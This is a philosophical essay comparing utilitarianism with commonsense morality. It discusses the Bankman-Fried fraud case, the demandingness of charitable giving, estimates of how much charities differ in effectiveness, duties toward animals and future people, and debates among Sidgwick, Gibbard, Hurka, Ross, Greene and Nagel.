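Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and controlled a trading firm, Alameda. He was a prominent backer of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the best ways of helping others. *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (ABC News, 2026) recounts that he promised FTX would keep customers' money secure and use it only for their cryptocurrency transactions. Instead he moved money to Alameda and spent it without authorisation, including for his own benefit. FTX collapsed in 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

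On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that people would eventually have got their money back. In June 2026 a federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument and upheld his conviction. It held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the court also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion. A judge had already refused him a new trial. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he applied for a presidential pardon in the same week as the appeal ruling.

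The court's reasoning is close to the commonsense view that taking the customers' money would have wronged them even if every investment had paid off. A utilitarian has to ask how likely the investments were to pay off, what good would have come from the money, and what would happen if people found out. Taking it still seems clearly wrong to a utilitarian, since billions of dollars of other people's savings were at risk, but unlike the commonsense verdict, this one depends on those facts.

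The courts did not need to decide what moral theory Bankman-Fried held. The main evidence from the trial is the testimony of Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda. According to press reports in October 2023, she said that he described himself as a utilitarian and thought that utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing did not work. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she could gain from damaging him. But the prosecution did not need this detail to prove fraud, and it seems unlikely that she would invent it.

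If her account is accurate, Bankman-Fried had considered arguments like those of Mill, Sidgwick and Hare and rejected them. Chappell has remarked that the people who deny that utilitarianism supports ordinary constraints in practice are overwhelmingly its opponents, but Bankman-Fried seems to have been an exception.

This refutes the idea that any intelligent person who accepts utilitarianism will see that it rules out fraud, but it does not show that utilitarianism made the fraud more likely. Suppose that one financial founder in 200 commits a serious fraud, whatever they believe about ethics. We should then expect about one fraudster among 200 utilitarian founders, and he would be famous, while nobody would write about the other 199. We don't know the real figures for either group. The testimony also does not show that his theory moved him to act, since people who take money for ordinary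 reasons often look for a respectable justification.

### The abusability objection

Chappell thinks that utilitarianism, properly understood, condemns conduct like Bankman-Fried's. One reason he gives is that someone who believes he has found a beneficial exception to a useful rule is probably mistaken. Another is that such conduct damages utilitarianism's reputation. Someone who acts competently on the theory could be expected to save many lives, so a scandal that puts others off it could result in many more deaths. On this reading, Bankman-Fried failed to act as utilitarianism requires, so his conduct is not an objection to the theory.

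A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, which a reader quoted in the comments under one of Chappell's essays, drew a different lesson. It called utilitarianism a lovely tool when people use it prudently, and expressly declined to blame it for the apparent fraud. But it complained that utilitarians never investigate when their tool contributes to disasters or makes its users dangerous to innocent people. The post accused the philosopher William MacAskill of putting everything down to Bankman-Fried's lack of integrity, and argued that utilitarians who do this will learn nothing about the tool. Chappell replied that he and the post might not disagree, since he was discussing what the theory justifies and the post was discussing how people might misuse it.

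According to the abusability objection, some people who accept utilitarianism will predictably do horrific things in the mistaken belief that they serve the greater good. If accepting utilitarianism did more harm than good overall, the theory would be self-effacing. Chappell (2023), in *The abusability objection*, considers how to guard against such mistakes and questions whether being self-effacing in this way counts against a theory. Parfit's distinction between what is useful to believe and what is true suggests that it doesn't.

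This reply defends the truth of utilitarianism, but a critic can accept the reply and still say that we should not rely on the theory. Suppose patients often misread a drug's label and take ten times the right dose. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the drug is safe when used properly, but doctors would still want a clearer label, and if that didn't help, they would prescribe something else.

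Since Mill, utilitarians have been improving their explanations of why people should keep promises and respect rights, and they teach these explanations along with the theory. Chappell is confident that anyone sophisticated enough to follow the debate can understand them. But if Ellison's account is right, Bankman-Fried understood these explanations and rejected them. A utilitarian's case against stealing rests on claims about consequences, which a clever person with a lot to gain can dispute. Someone who thinks the money just isn't his to take has less to dispute, though he may tell himself that he is only borrowing it.

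People have also appealed to loyalty, honour and religion to excuse terrible acts, and commonsense morality includes at least the first two. A critic who makes this objection therefore has to show that utilitarianism is more open to abuse than the morality people would otherwise hold, and that the extra harm outweighs the good its more conscientious followers do. The drug's critics would have to make the same comparison if it also saved lives that no other drug could save.

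One way to reduce the risk is to encourage impartial concern for strangers without encouraging willingness to harm some people to help others. Chappell thinks effective altruism needs only the concern for strangers, and results from the Oxford scale suggest that many people already combine strong concern for strangers with reluctance to do harm. But this means promoting one part of utilitarianism instead of the whole theory. Among the moral philosophers, who are most likely to have accepted or rejected utilitarianism as a theory, those more concerned for strangers also tended to be more accepting of harm.

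## Where the two still give different advice on helping strangers, animals and future people

The arguments from bias, lost trust and bad example give utilitarians strong reasons not to lie, steal or kill, but they give a well-off donor no reason to keep her money. So a critic can accept all those arguments and still object that utilitarianism has implications most people reject. It implies that people should help far more than they do, choose whom to help by how much good the help will do, and count the welfare of distant strangers, animals and people who don't exist yet.

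*The Demandingness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, concedes that people need some money and rest to keep going and that a movement of ascetics might attract few recruits, but it says most of us could still do more to help others.

### Schubert and Caviola's middle position

Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola, who study the psychology of helping, think utilitarians should live fairly ordinary lives with some unusual features. They should keep the usual virtues of honesty, trustworthiness and kindness, partly to protect their reputation. Schubert and Caviola add six more: moderate altruism, concern for those outside one's own group, a focus on effectiveness, truth-seeking, willingness to collaborate, and the determination to act on one's principles over many years.

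Schubert and Caviola allow utilitarians to favour family and friends because this preference is very hard to change. When Israeli kibbutzim tried raising children communally, parents still wanted a special relationship with their own children. Outside the personal circle, Schubert and Caviola ask for impartiality. A utilitarian could pay for her daughter's violin lessons, but she should not prefer a hospice to a malaria charity because the hospice is nearby. The kibbutz example does little to settle whether she may pay school fees, since parents can raise and love their own children without buying expensive schooling.

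Schubert and Caviola give several reasons for moderate rather than extreme giving. Very few people give away almost everything, which suggests that it is extremely hard. Those who try may burn out, put other people off, or lose the incentive to earn, since giving away every extra dollar works like a 100% tax. Most people can also do at least a hundred times more good by choosing better charities, while giving more would make a much smaller difference and probably be a greater sacrifice.

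### What a donor's money can do

Saving a life costs much more than the $100 that philosophers often assume in cases like the new shoes. In *Our Top Charities* (2025), GiveWell, which researches cost-effective giving, lists four programmes and estimates the average cost of saving a life through its 2022–2024 funding for each. The estimates are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 for mosquito nets.

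If saving a life costs $4,500, the price of the shoes pays for about a forty-fifth of a life. If a rescued child lives another 50 years, spending that money on clean shoes instead of donating it deprives a stranger of more than a year of life on average. Utilitarianism therefore still favors donating at this more realistic price.

These estimates are uncertain. *GiveWell should fund an SMC replication* argues that the research on preventive malaria medicine found a small and imprecise effect, and that other treatments delivered at the same time make the results hard to apply elsewhere. But even if saving a life cost three times as much as estimated, the money spent on the shoes could still have given a stranger about four more months of life.

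The donor is also unlikely to run out of people to help. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the programmes it funded in the year to January 2026 should save about 86,000 lives, while more than four million young children die every year in low- and middle-income countries. GiveWell (2024) generally expects the cost of saving a life to rise over time, so later donations may achieve less.

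### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

Schubert and Caviola's claim about charities rests largely on a survey. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020) asked 45 experts how much more cost-effective the best charity helping the world's poorest people is than an average one. The median answer was 100 times, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 200 times. The researchers treated the median as the best available estimate, but it is based on expert guesses that varied widely.

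*How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) re-examines the data behind Toby Ord's 2013 analysis of about a hundred health programmes in poor countries. The top 2.5% of programmes prevented about 50 times as much ill health per dollar as the median programme, but only 11 times as much as the mean, which a few excellent programmes raise. On these figures, a donor whose current programme is close to the median can prevent about 50 times as much ill health by switching to one in the top 2.5%. A donor who picks at random will sometimes choose an excellent programme, so choosing carefully would prevent only about 11 times as much on average.

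Even 11 is probably too high, because the programmes with the best scores tend to have them partly because of errors in their favour. The data implied that spending $1,000 on mosquito nets would save 90 years of healthy life. GiveWell's 2022 estimate implied about 6, partly because other funders had already taken the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours guesses that the best measurable programmes in a field are really 3 to 10 times better than the mean.

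The difference is larger for donors who now give to charities in rich countries. In the same collection of data, the top 2.5% of British public health programmes gained about 15 years of healthy life per £1,000, while the average programme in poor countries gained 23 per $1,000. The Happier Lives Institute's *The best charities to donate to* (2025) measures charities by the happiness they produce, and describes its top five as both 131 times and about 1,000 times better than typical British charities. Another of the institute's posts calls the 1,000-fold difference its current best guess. A factor of 100 seems believable for someone who switches from a typical domestic charity to one of the best abroad, but is probably too high for someone who already gives sensibly in poor countries.

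Most people think the differences between charities are small. The median American in the 2020 research guessed that the best charity for the global poor was 1.5 to 2 times better than average, depending on the question, and thought it could save a life for $100. In an April 2025 poll of 1,999 Americans for the Happier Lives Institute, which asked about charities of every kind, the median guess was 3 times better. So part of the disagreement about giving is factual.

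Learning how much charities differ in effectiveness changes how some people give. Caviola and colleagues asked 423 Americans either to give an imaginary $100 to a highly effective charity or to give it $60 and an average charity $40. When told that the better charity was 1.5 times as effective, 38% gave it everything. When told it was 100 times as effective, 56% did, but the other 44% still gave $40 to the average charity. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, likewise found that donors lack both the knowledge and the motivation to give effectively.

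### Whether moderate giving does the most good

Suppose a donor takes home $80,000 a year. She can give to a charity that saves a life for $4,500 or to a typical charity that does a hundredth as much good per dollar. The table shows how much good she would do each year, measured in lives saved.

| Charity | She gives 10% ($8,000) | She gives 50% ($40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.02 | 0.09 |
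| Highly effective | 1.8 | 8.9 |

Schubert and Caviola are right that she should change charities first. That multiplies the good she does by 100, while giving half her income instead of a tenth multiplies it by only five. But she can do both, and the hundredfold difference is a poor reason for her to stop at 10%, because a better charity makes a larger gift more valuable. Raising her gift to 50% saves about seven more lives a year with the effective charity, compared with less than a tenth of a life with the typical one.

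Burnout is a better reason to give less, but only if it is severe. If she gives half her income for six years and then stops, she will have given as much as she would by giving a tenth for thirty years. Giving half would be the worse choice if she burned out sooner or if burnout damaged her career, and her own unhappiness also counts against it. Burnout seems a more serious risk for an aid worker who never takes a weekend off than for an accountant who lives on $40,000.

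The comparison with a 100% tax applies to people who give away everything they earn above a fixed amount. A donor who gives half her income keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar. If she starts out earning $80,000, her income would have to fall by 80%, to $16,000, before half of it was no more than a tenth of what she earned originally. Some people would work less if they kept less, but few would cut back that much.

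The effect on other people depends on what she tells them, and she can recommend 10% in public while quietly giving more. That hardly anyone gives so much is also weak evidence that hardly anyone could. Few drivers wore seat belts before the law required it, even though wearing one wasn't very hard.

So the argument for moderation works for an exhausted nurse on a modest wage, and for someone whose guilt about money makes it hard to function. It fails for a retired couple with far more savings than they will need, or for an heir who did nothing to earn the money, since giving it away would not weaken any incentive to earn it. It fails most clearly for anyone writing a will, because giving after death can't cause burnout. For people in between, it doesn't support any particular percentage. They could give a little more each year and stop when it began to harm their health or work.

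### Whether common sense should change

Sidgwick knew the objection that utilitarianism asks too much. *How much more demanding is utilitarianism than common sense morality?* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2013) broadly agrees with his response. But it argues that conditions have changed so much since Victorian times that the gap between what utilitarianism and common sense demand is now wider, and that common sense should change to close it.

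The gap may have widened since Sidgwick's day, because his premise that most people can do little good for more than a few others was more plausible then. A Victorian clerk could not have looked up which programmes save the most children in Nigeria and donated to one the same day.

Even so, Sidgwick asked a lot of the rich. Skelton, in *Utilitarian Practical Ethics*, quotes an essay in which Sidgwick wrote that people with ample means would seem to have a clear duty to spend only what they and their families need to stay healthy and work efficiently, so that they could use the rest to relieve distress. The only obstacle he saw to this judgment was the widespread belief that spending on culture meets a social need, which would make cultural spending easier for the donor to defend than a new pair of shoes.

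The wider gap between commonsense morality and utilitarianism doesn't by itself show which of them should change. If people may neglect distant strangers because they can't help them, they lose that permission once they can. But many people think they may spend their money on themselves because it is their money and their life, and that reason is no weaker now than it was in 1874. So the historical argument is strong against the first reason for not helping but weak against the second.

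David Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007) addresses the second group. In Sobel's example, Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die without one of them. Critics say that utilitarianism is too demanding of Joe if it requires him to give her a kidney. They don't say that ordinary morality is too demanding of Sally when it permits him to refuse, although her loss would be greater. Sobel concludes that the objection already assumes that the losses a morality requires people to bear matter more than the losses it allows them to suffer.

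This seems right, but defenders of common sense can accept it. They think it matters whether a morality demands Joe's kidney or merely fails to save Sally, and they can reject utilitarianism for that reason. Their position is stronger for kidneys than for money, which governments already take from the rich to help the poor. However, *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018) observes that anyone who accepts a duty to promote other people's welfare has to explain why that duty is limited enough to let us pursue our own.

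### Singer's argument from the drowning child

Singer tried to show that ordinary beliefs already support a demanding duty. Most people think you must save a child from drowning in a shallow pond, even if it ruins your clothes. In 1972 he explained this by the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He argued that we ought to donate to aid agencies because doing so can prevent suffering and death. On this strong version of the principle, we should give until giving more would harm us as much as it helped others. Singer also offered a weaker version, which lets us stop when we would have to sacrifice anything morally significant, but we would still have to forgo things like new shoes.

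In *Rethinking Singer*, Luczak (2025) argues that none of the versions of his argument that Singer published over the following decades validly proves a duty to donate to aid agencies. Donating is only one way to prevent suffering, and we could instead volunteer, give blood or campaign for better economic policies. One version is valid once we add the premise that extreme poverty exists, but its conclusion is only that we ought to prevent some of that poverty.

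Luczak repairs the argument by adding the premise that we ought to help in the most effective way. He doubts that this premise is common sense, since it has "a whiff of utilitarianism about it". He also thinks it is unacceptable, because it might require someone who has devoted her life to reforming unjust institutions to abandon that work and fund an aid agency that relieves more suffering. She would then lose a commitment that makes her who she is.

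Luczak is right about the logic, but Singer can repair his argument more simply. His principle applies to every bad thing we could prevent, so helping in one way doesn't end the duty to help in others. A woman who gives blood on Monday and still has $4,500 she doesn't need can prevent another death on Tuesday, and for most people donating is the only practical way to do that. Singer could add that, whatever else we have done, we can still prevent further deaths by donating, and that no other way of preventing them takes so little sacrifice. This doesn't require anyone to choose the most effective charity. It also doesn't require Luczak's campaigner to give up her campaign, if the campaign is of comparable moral importance.

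The principle becomes hard to accept as common sense when it is applied repeatedly. Nearly everyone would save one drowning child, but if a different child were drowning every morning for forty years, many people would think that at some point they had done enough. Ordinary beliefs about the pond therefore support a duty to give, but not to give as much as utilitarianism requires.

In public, Singer has usually asked for much less than his strong principle implies. Skelton lists his proposals: a tenth of income from the rich, at least 1% from anyone who can afford it, 5% from the comfortably off, and, in one essay, everything above $30,000. Singer justified the modest figures partly by their results. He also pointed out that he and three philosophers with other views, including Hooker, accept at least moderately demanding duties to the poor. At 5%, the donor on $80,000 would give $4,000 a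 year, nearly enough to save a life. Giving this much would be a large change for many people, and they could accept it without becoming utilitarians.

Common sense also partly supports choosing by effectiveness. Suppose a rescuer could swim to one child or to a boat with a hundred children, at the same risk to herself. If she chose the one child for no special reason, most people would condemn her, even if the swim was so dangerous that staying ashore would have been permissible. The philosopher Theron Pummer has similarly argued that it can be wrong to give to a worse charity even when it isn't wrong to give nothing. But ordinary morality accepts more reasons for choosing the less effective option than utilitarianism does. It allows a donor to support the hospice that cared for her father, while utilitarianism allows this only if her gratitude, or something else about the gift, has good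 enough effects.

### Accommodation and reform

People also differ over what counts as common sense. In *Deep Pragmatism*, Greene, a Harvard psychologist, imagines a collectivist tribe and an individualist tribe that move onto the same new pasture. Each tribe has rules that let its own members cooperate, but the two sets of rules conflict, and so do the tribes' gods and leaders. Greene calls this the tragedy of commonsense morality. In the more familiar tragedy of the commons, selfishness ruins a shared resource, but these tribes may fight even if their members are unselfish, because they disagree about how to live together.

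As Kraaijeveld and Sauer (2018) explain in *Metamorality without Moral Truth*, Greene thinks the tribes need a further morality to settle their disputes. He proposes a form of utilitarianism he calls deep pragmatism, because he thinks members of every tribe understand the value of happiness. His defence of utilitarianism starts from the clash between societies' rules, whereas Sidgwick looked for a utilitarian rationale for one society's rules.

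In *Moral Tribes*, Greene uses two strategies when utilitarianism seems to have absurd implications. Accommodation means arguing that it doesn't have those implications in the real world. Reform means accepting that it does and arguing that common sense should change. He combines the two on charity, arguing that a utilitarian shouldn't give so much that she breaks down, but that most people should give more than they do.

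Indirect utilitarian justifications of commonsense morality can look suspiciously easy to produce. Almost any habit has some good effect, so a clever utilitarian can justify almost any verdict she wants to keep. A banker might defend his yacht by saying it helps him relax, earn more and befriend other donors. A Victorian could have defended excluding women from universities by predicting that reform would unsettle families.

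One way to test such a defence is to remove the good effect and see whether the verdict changes. If the banker would still keep the yacht after learning that walking relaxes him just as well, he wasn't keeping it to relax. Another test is to compare the benefit with that of the alternative. A parent may say that her daughter's education will help the daughter do good later. That is a real benefit, but the parent has to ask how much more good the expensive school will lead her daughter to do than a free one would, and whether the difference is worth several lives now.

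Accommodation passes these tests only in some cases. Burnout explains why an exhausted nurse should keep her money, but this reason no longer applies when she writes her will. The value of trust explains why a charity shouldn't lie to donors, even for a good cause. But an argument is no longer utilitarian if it justifies everything its author already does, regardless of the facts.

### Duties utilitarianism adds and duties it overrides

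Where the two still differ, utilitarianism sometimes requires what ordinary morality merely permits, and sometimes requires people to break an ordinary duty.

| Utilitarian advice, if there are no further effects | Ordinary view | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| A donor without dependants should give half her income | She may, but need not | Adds a duty |
| She should choose a malaria charity over the local hospice | She may choose either | Adds a duty |
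| She should break a pledge to the hospice to fund the malaria charity | She must keep the pledge | Overrides a duty |
| A parent should send the school fees to a charity | She should put her daughter first | Overrides a duty |

Sidgwick's worries about innovators apply mainly to cases where utilitarianism overrides a commonsense duty, but cases where it adds a duty are much more common. The donor could give more every payday, whereas few people ever make a pledge that they could do a lot of good by breaking.

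A single gift can involve both kinds of difference, because the donor's money is limited. If she gives away half her income, she fulfills a duty that utilitarianism adds to commonsense morality, but she may then be unable to fulfill an ordinary duty to help her brother when he loses his job. A utilitarian could avoid this by keeping some savings for the people who rely on her, though she would have to show that keeping the money for them does enough good.

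### Animals

Greene says that everyone's happiness counts equally. Kraaijeveld and Sauer discuss Kevin Tobia's complaint that Greene doesn't make clear whether "everyone" includes animals and future people. This matters because Greene recommends utilitarianism as a way to settle disputes between tribes, and animals and future people have no tribe to argue for them. The tribes could make peace on terms that are terrible for animals and future people, which a utilitarian who counts all well-being couldn't accept.

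Ordinary morality already condemns cruelty to animals. In a 2015 Gallup poll, about a third of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation. Most of the others said animals deserve some protection but people may still use them for their own benefit. These views are hard to reconcile with what people eat, since factory farms raise and kill billions of animals a year in conditions that few customers would defend.

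The utilitarian case for avoiding factory-farmed meat starts from something most people believe. It adds a duty to commonsense morality, but usually one that requires little sacrifice. This duty can occasionally conflict with an ordinary one, as when a grandmother has cooked a chicken for a guest, but a utilitarian could eat meat on those occasions and still avoid most of the harm. Humane farming raises the separate question of whether painless killing is wrong.

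The disagreement is much deeper when people have to choose between animals and humans. Suppose $4,500 could save a child who would live another 50 years, or move 50,000 hens out of cages for a year. If each hen's gain was worth a five-hundredth of a year of good human life, the hens would gain the equivalent of 100 years, and utilitarianism would favour them. Most people would be appalled by a donor who let the child die. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to compare a hen's well-being with a child's. But utilitarians still have to make some estimate, which people who simply put humans first can avoid.

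Accommodation won't remove this conflict. A donor might avoid advertising a preference for hens because it could make people think less of utilitarians, but that is no reason not to help them privately. She could reasonably doubt that hens have much well-being at stake. If the evidence removed that doubt, she would have to choose the hens or give up utilitarianism.

### Future people

Utilitarians also give a person's well-being the same weight whenever that person lives. On the common version that aims at the largest total well-being, creating happy people is good, as is helping people who will exist anyway. Most people care about the world their grandchildren will live in, but they don't think a couple has a duty to have another child just because the child would be happy.

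In a 2019 study, Schubert, Caviola and Nadira Faber adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's to test how much people care about future generations. Participants compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A utilitarian who counts possible future people would usually say that the second catastrophe is far worse than the first, because it also prevents all later generations. In the basic version, fewer than a quarter of participants saw a bigger difference between the two catastrophes than between peace and the first. When the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, about half did. So some of the disagreement may come from what people happen to think about, but much of it remained even after they were reminded of the future.

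Future people could make utilitarianism more demanding than global poverty does. If every well-off person gave a fair share to the poor, each would need to give less. *The Demandingness Objection* points out that the long-term future might still call for large sacrifices from everyone, even after we had all done a great deal for others. Suppose 100 trillion people could live in the future, and a $4,500 gift would lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. On average, the gift would save 100 future lives, whereas the same sum would save one child's life now.

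That calculation is much less trustworthy than the one for mosquito nets. Researchers can count children who sleep under nets, but nobody can observe a one-in-a-trillion change in the risk of extinction, and a small error in the estimate could reverse the answer. The long-run effects of almost any policy are also hard to guess. A utilitarian who takes these problems seriously may end up giving to the malaria charity, but unlike many people, she could not say that the living have a stronger claim simply because they are alive.

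Many precautions are worth taking on either view. Preventing a pandemic protects people alive today as well as their descendants, so someone who cares only about the next fifty years has good reason to fund disease surveillance. The advice differs when a precaution would help only people centuries from now, as would a sealed store of seeds and technical manuals for the survivors of a collapse. Ordinary morality would let a donor fund such a store if she wanted to, whereas utilitarianism could require her to, even if the same money could save children from dying of malaria today.

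## What agreement about actions would show about the two theories

Two theories can recommend the same actions for different reasons. So if utilitarianism and commonsense morality agreed about what to do in nearly every real situation, including those where they now seem to differ over charity and animals, that alone wouldn't show that ordinary morality had been on the right track all along, as a utilitarian might conclude, or that nobody needs utilitarianism, as a defender of ordinary morality might conclude.

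### Sidgwick's natural transition

Sidgwick wanted to show "a natural transition" from common sense to utilitarianism, like the one a craft goes through when scientific methods replace trained instinct. He did not claim that the usefulness of ordinary rules proved utilitarianism.

*The Limits of Utilitarianism* (Miller and Williams 1982) includes two essays on this idea, one by Allan Gibbard and one by John Simmons. Gibbard develops the comparison with crafts. Craftsmen may revere the rules of their trade without knowing what the rules are for, but they gradually stop respecting a rule that often spoils their work. A potter, for example, might dry every pot for nine days because his master did. Once he learns that damp clay cracks in the kiln, he can weigh the pots to see whether they have stopped losing water, and fire a thin cup after three days. On Gibbard's reading of Sidgwick, people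 likewise lose respect for a moral rule when obeying it often makes them unhappy, even if they never thought of happiness as its purpose. Utilitarianism makes the goal explicit, so people can use economics and surveys to pursue it.

The potter accepts the scientific explanation because he already wanted pots that don't crack. People who keep promises haven't agreed that the purpose of promises is to produce happiness, and many would deny it. So anyone who compares promise-keeping to a craft is assuming the main point in dispute.

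Simmons compares Sidgwick's argument with one he finds in Mill. Mill argues that considerations of utility already guide people who accept ordinary rules, whether they know it or not, so it would be irrational for them to reject the principle of utility. Sidgwick argues that ordinary rules conflict with one another, and that utilitarianism is the best way to settle the conflicts while keeping most of the rules. Simmons thinks Sidgwick's argument also needs Mill's claim about guidance, because a principle that doesn't capture the spirit of the rules would only impose order for the sake of order. But the two arguments are in tension, because a closer match between utilitarianism and common sense makes it more plausible that utility guides us but leaves less for utilitarianism to correct.

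Simmons doubts that utility guides us. We normally say that someone has an unconscious aim if their behaviour closely fits it and nothing else explains the behaviour as well. We are more confident if they come to recognise the aim as their own. A woman brought up to think that lying is wrong whatever its effects may notice that honesty is useful, but she won't recognise usefulness as her reason for being honest. In his introduction to the volume, William Williams adds that even a perfect match between our behaviour and utility wouldn't show that utility guides us. Most people like salt and need some to stay healthy, but understanding that they need it isn't why they like it.

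Simmons also describes another history that would fit Sidgwick's evidence, in which some ordinary rules come from a belief in human dignity. These rules do a great deal of good, though never quite as much as rules with more exceptions would. People keep them as long as the results are tolerable and would give them up only if the results became terrible. An observer might mistake these people for unconscious utilitarians, but happiness is only one of the things they care about.

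### Which theory the agreement would support

Scholars disagree about whether Sidgwick used utilitarianism's match with common sense as evidence for the theory. Skelton (2010) describes the dispute in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*. John Rawls thought Sidgwick justified utilitarianism by showing that it fits our considered judgments better than its rivals do. Peter Singer replied that Sidgwick relied on self-evident principles, and at times suggested that Sidgwick discussed common sense only to persuade people who already trusted it. Skelton agrees with Singer about the self-evident principles and argues that common sense has no evidential role in Sidgwick's case. But Hooker (2000), in *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality*, finds a coherentist element in the argument, meaning that utilitarianism gains some support from fitting our other moral beliefs.

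A utilitarian today faces the same choice about whether to treat ordinary judgments as evidence. If they are not evidence, agreement with them does not support utilitarianism. If they are, each disagreement counts against utilitarianism unless the utilitarian can explain the ordinary judgment as a mistake. Sidgwick attributed such mistakes to causes like narrow sympathy and ignorance of consequences. Simmons objects that Sidgwick showed how these mistakes might arise but not that they did.

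Gibbard imagines a society whose moral views contain no distortions such as outdated rules or false beliefs. If Sidgwick is right about how moral rules develop, its members would respect the rules that make their society happiest. They would therefore condemn a surgeon who broke the rule against killing patients, even in the rare case where killing one did the most good. So if Sidgwick is right, we should expect to have the intuitions that critics use against act utilitarianism.

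Gibbard then argues that our moral judgments are most likely to amount to knowledge, if they ever do, when we judge acts in our own society and nothing distorts our views. On Sidgwick's account, those judgments would agree with a form of rule utilitarianism, on which an act is right if the most beneficial rules for the agent's society permit it. So the argument supports rule utilitarianism, not the act utilitarianism Sidgwick defended. Gibbard leaves open whether people who reflected further would become act utilitarians.

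The argument assumes that a process that responds only to happiness can be an ideal way of finding out what is right. Someone who thinks promises matter in themselves would call such a process distorted, because it ignores something important. Gibbard presents the argument only as a sketch, and he doesn't believe Sidgwick's account is correct. He suspects, for example, that powerful people's happiness has influenced moral codes more than other people's has.

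### Duties that hold other things equal

Thomas Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, thinks Sidgwick overlooked the most serious rival to his explanation. W. D. Ross, writing after Sidgwick's death, held that ordinary duties, which he called prima facie duties, hold only other things being equal. I have duties to keep promises, to compensate people I have harmed and to relieve distress, and when they conflict I must judge which is most important in the circumstances. If I miss lunch with a friend to help at the scene of an accident, I do the right thing, but the promise still has some force, so I should regret breaking it and may owe my friend another lunch.

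Hurka argues that Sidgwick tended to treat absolute rules as the only alternative to a morality of consequences. When Sidgwick found that people make exceptions to a rule to avoid bad results, he inferred that the rule must rest on its results. But people can give some weight to consequences while also giving weight to other things.

Sidgwick claimed that the duty to compensate people we have harmed follows directly from benevolence. If it did, Hurka points out, it wouldn't matter whether I gave a benefit to the person I had harmed or an equal benefit to someone else. Suppose I back my car into a neighbour's fence. Most people think I should pay for the repair even if the money would do slightly more good elsewhere, but that the fence can wait if a stranger needs the money for life-saving treatment. Ross's view explains both judgments. A utilitarian can explain why the stranger's life comes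 first, but has to find some further bad effect of not paying my neighbour to explain why I shouldn't give the money to someone who needs it slightly more.

Hurka finds the same pattern in ordinary views about lying and killing. Most people would lie to a sick person to prevent serious harm, but not to make their day slightly better. They might also accept killing one person to save a million, but not to save five. Ross's view and a careful utilitarianism imply the same action in most real choices, so their agreement does little to show which theory is right.

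Utilitarians can fairly claim more credit than Ross for matching ordinary morality, but only if they estimate the consequences before looking at the ordinary verdict. Ross gave no formula for weighing duties, so he could adjust the weights to fit whatever people already believed. A utilitarian's advice depends on facts about well-being, which could have turned out to conflict with ordinary morality, and a theory deserves more credit for a match it could have missed. But if utilitarians start with the verdict and then search for good effects, they are adjusting their estimates just as freely. Sidgwick also admitted that he could compare pleasures only roughly, and Hurka thinks it was unfair of him to reject ordinary duties for lacking exact weights.

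Baumann, in *A New Position in Metaethics*, suggests that if the best moral theories agree about what we should do, we may have more reason to trust their verdicts but no reason to prefer one theory's explanation of those verdicts to another's. Baumann calls this view constructive deonticism and models it on Bas van Fraassen's view that accepting a scientific theory means believing only what it implies about things we can observe. On Baumann's view, a human rights lawyer could use the language of rights to protect people without deciding whether human rights really exist.

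Baumann endorses this view only tentatively. It seems reasonable if the theories agree in every possible case. But utilitarianism and Ross's view agree, at most, in nearly every real case, so we can still test their explanations in imagined cases where they differ. The results will be useful only if our judgments about those cases are at least somewhat reliable.

### Useful reflexes or moral insights

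Joshua Greene and Peter Singer doubt that our intuitions about such cases are worth much when they conflict with utilitarianism. Most people think it permissible to send a runaway trolley onto a side track where it will kill one worker instead of five, but wrong to push the stranger in the footbridge dilemma. Greene explains the second judgment as an emotional reflex that evolved because it discouraged violence within groups. Singer has argued that our ancestors could hurt one another only at close quarters, by hitting or pushing, so we react strongly to pushing and hardly at all to moving a switch. He thinks the age of a method of killing makes no moral difference, and concludes that we should not let the reaction guide our theory.

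In *You Can't Learn About Morality from Brain Scans*, Nagel summarises the evidence Greene relies on. A part of the brain associated with emotion becomes more active when people consider pushing the stranger, and a part associated with calculation becomes more active when they consider the switch. People with damage to the emotional area were five times as likely as others to approve of pushing. Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are fast and usually good enough, but in his view they don't give us access to moral truth.

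Greene doesn't think that a judgment is mistaken just because it involves emotion. He compares our reaction to the footbridge case to an optical illusion in which two equal lines seem to differ in length even after we measure them. Nagel replies that counting lives is not like measuring lines. Everyone accepts a ruler as the test of length, but utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether the number of lives settles what we may do.

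Nagel also thinks that the distinction between the two trolley cases could belong to a defensible system of rights, in which each person has a sphere that others may not invade. Such a system has to draw boundaries, and some of them will look arbitrary. He adds that Greene wrongly equates impartiality with maximising happiness. Rawls, for instance, wanted to give everyone equal consideration but objected to imposing a severe loss on one person for the sake of many small gains to others.

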